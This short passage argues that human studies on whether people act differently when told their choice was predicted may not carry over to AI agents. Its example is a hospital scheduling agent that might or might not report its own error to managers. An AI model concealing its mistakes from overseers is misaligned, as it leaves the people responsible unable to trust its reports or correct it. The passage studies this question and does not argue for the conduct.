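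The results can't be applied to AI agents, because every chooser in these studies was a person. People's estimates of about 62% presumably came from general impressions of AI. The hospital's scheduling agent could have much better reason to believe that somebody had predicted it, such as knowing that the managers held a copy of its weights. It might also behave no differently when it heard the word "prediction". These studies don't show whether the agent would be more likely to report its error if the managers falsely told it that they had forecast its choice.
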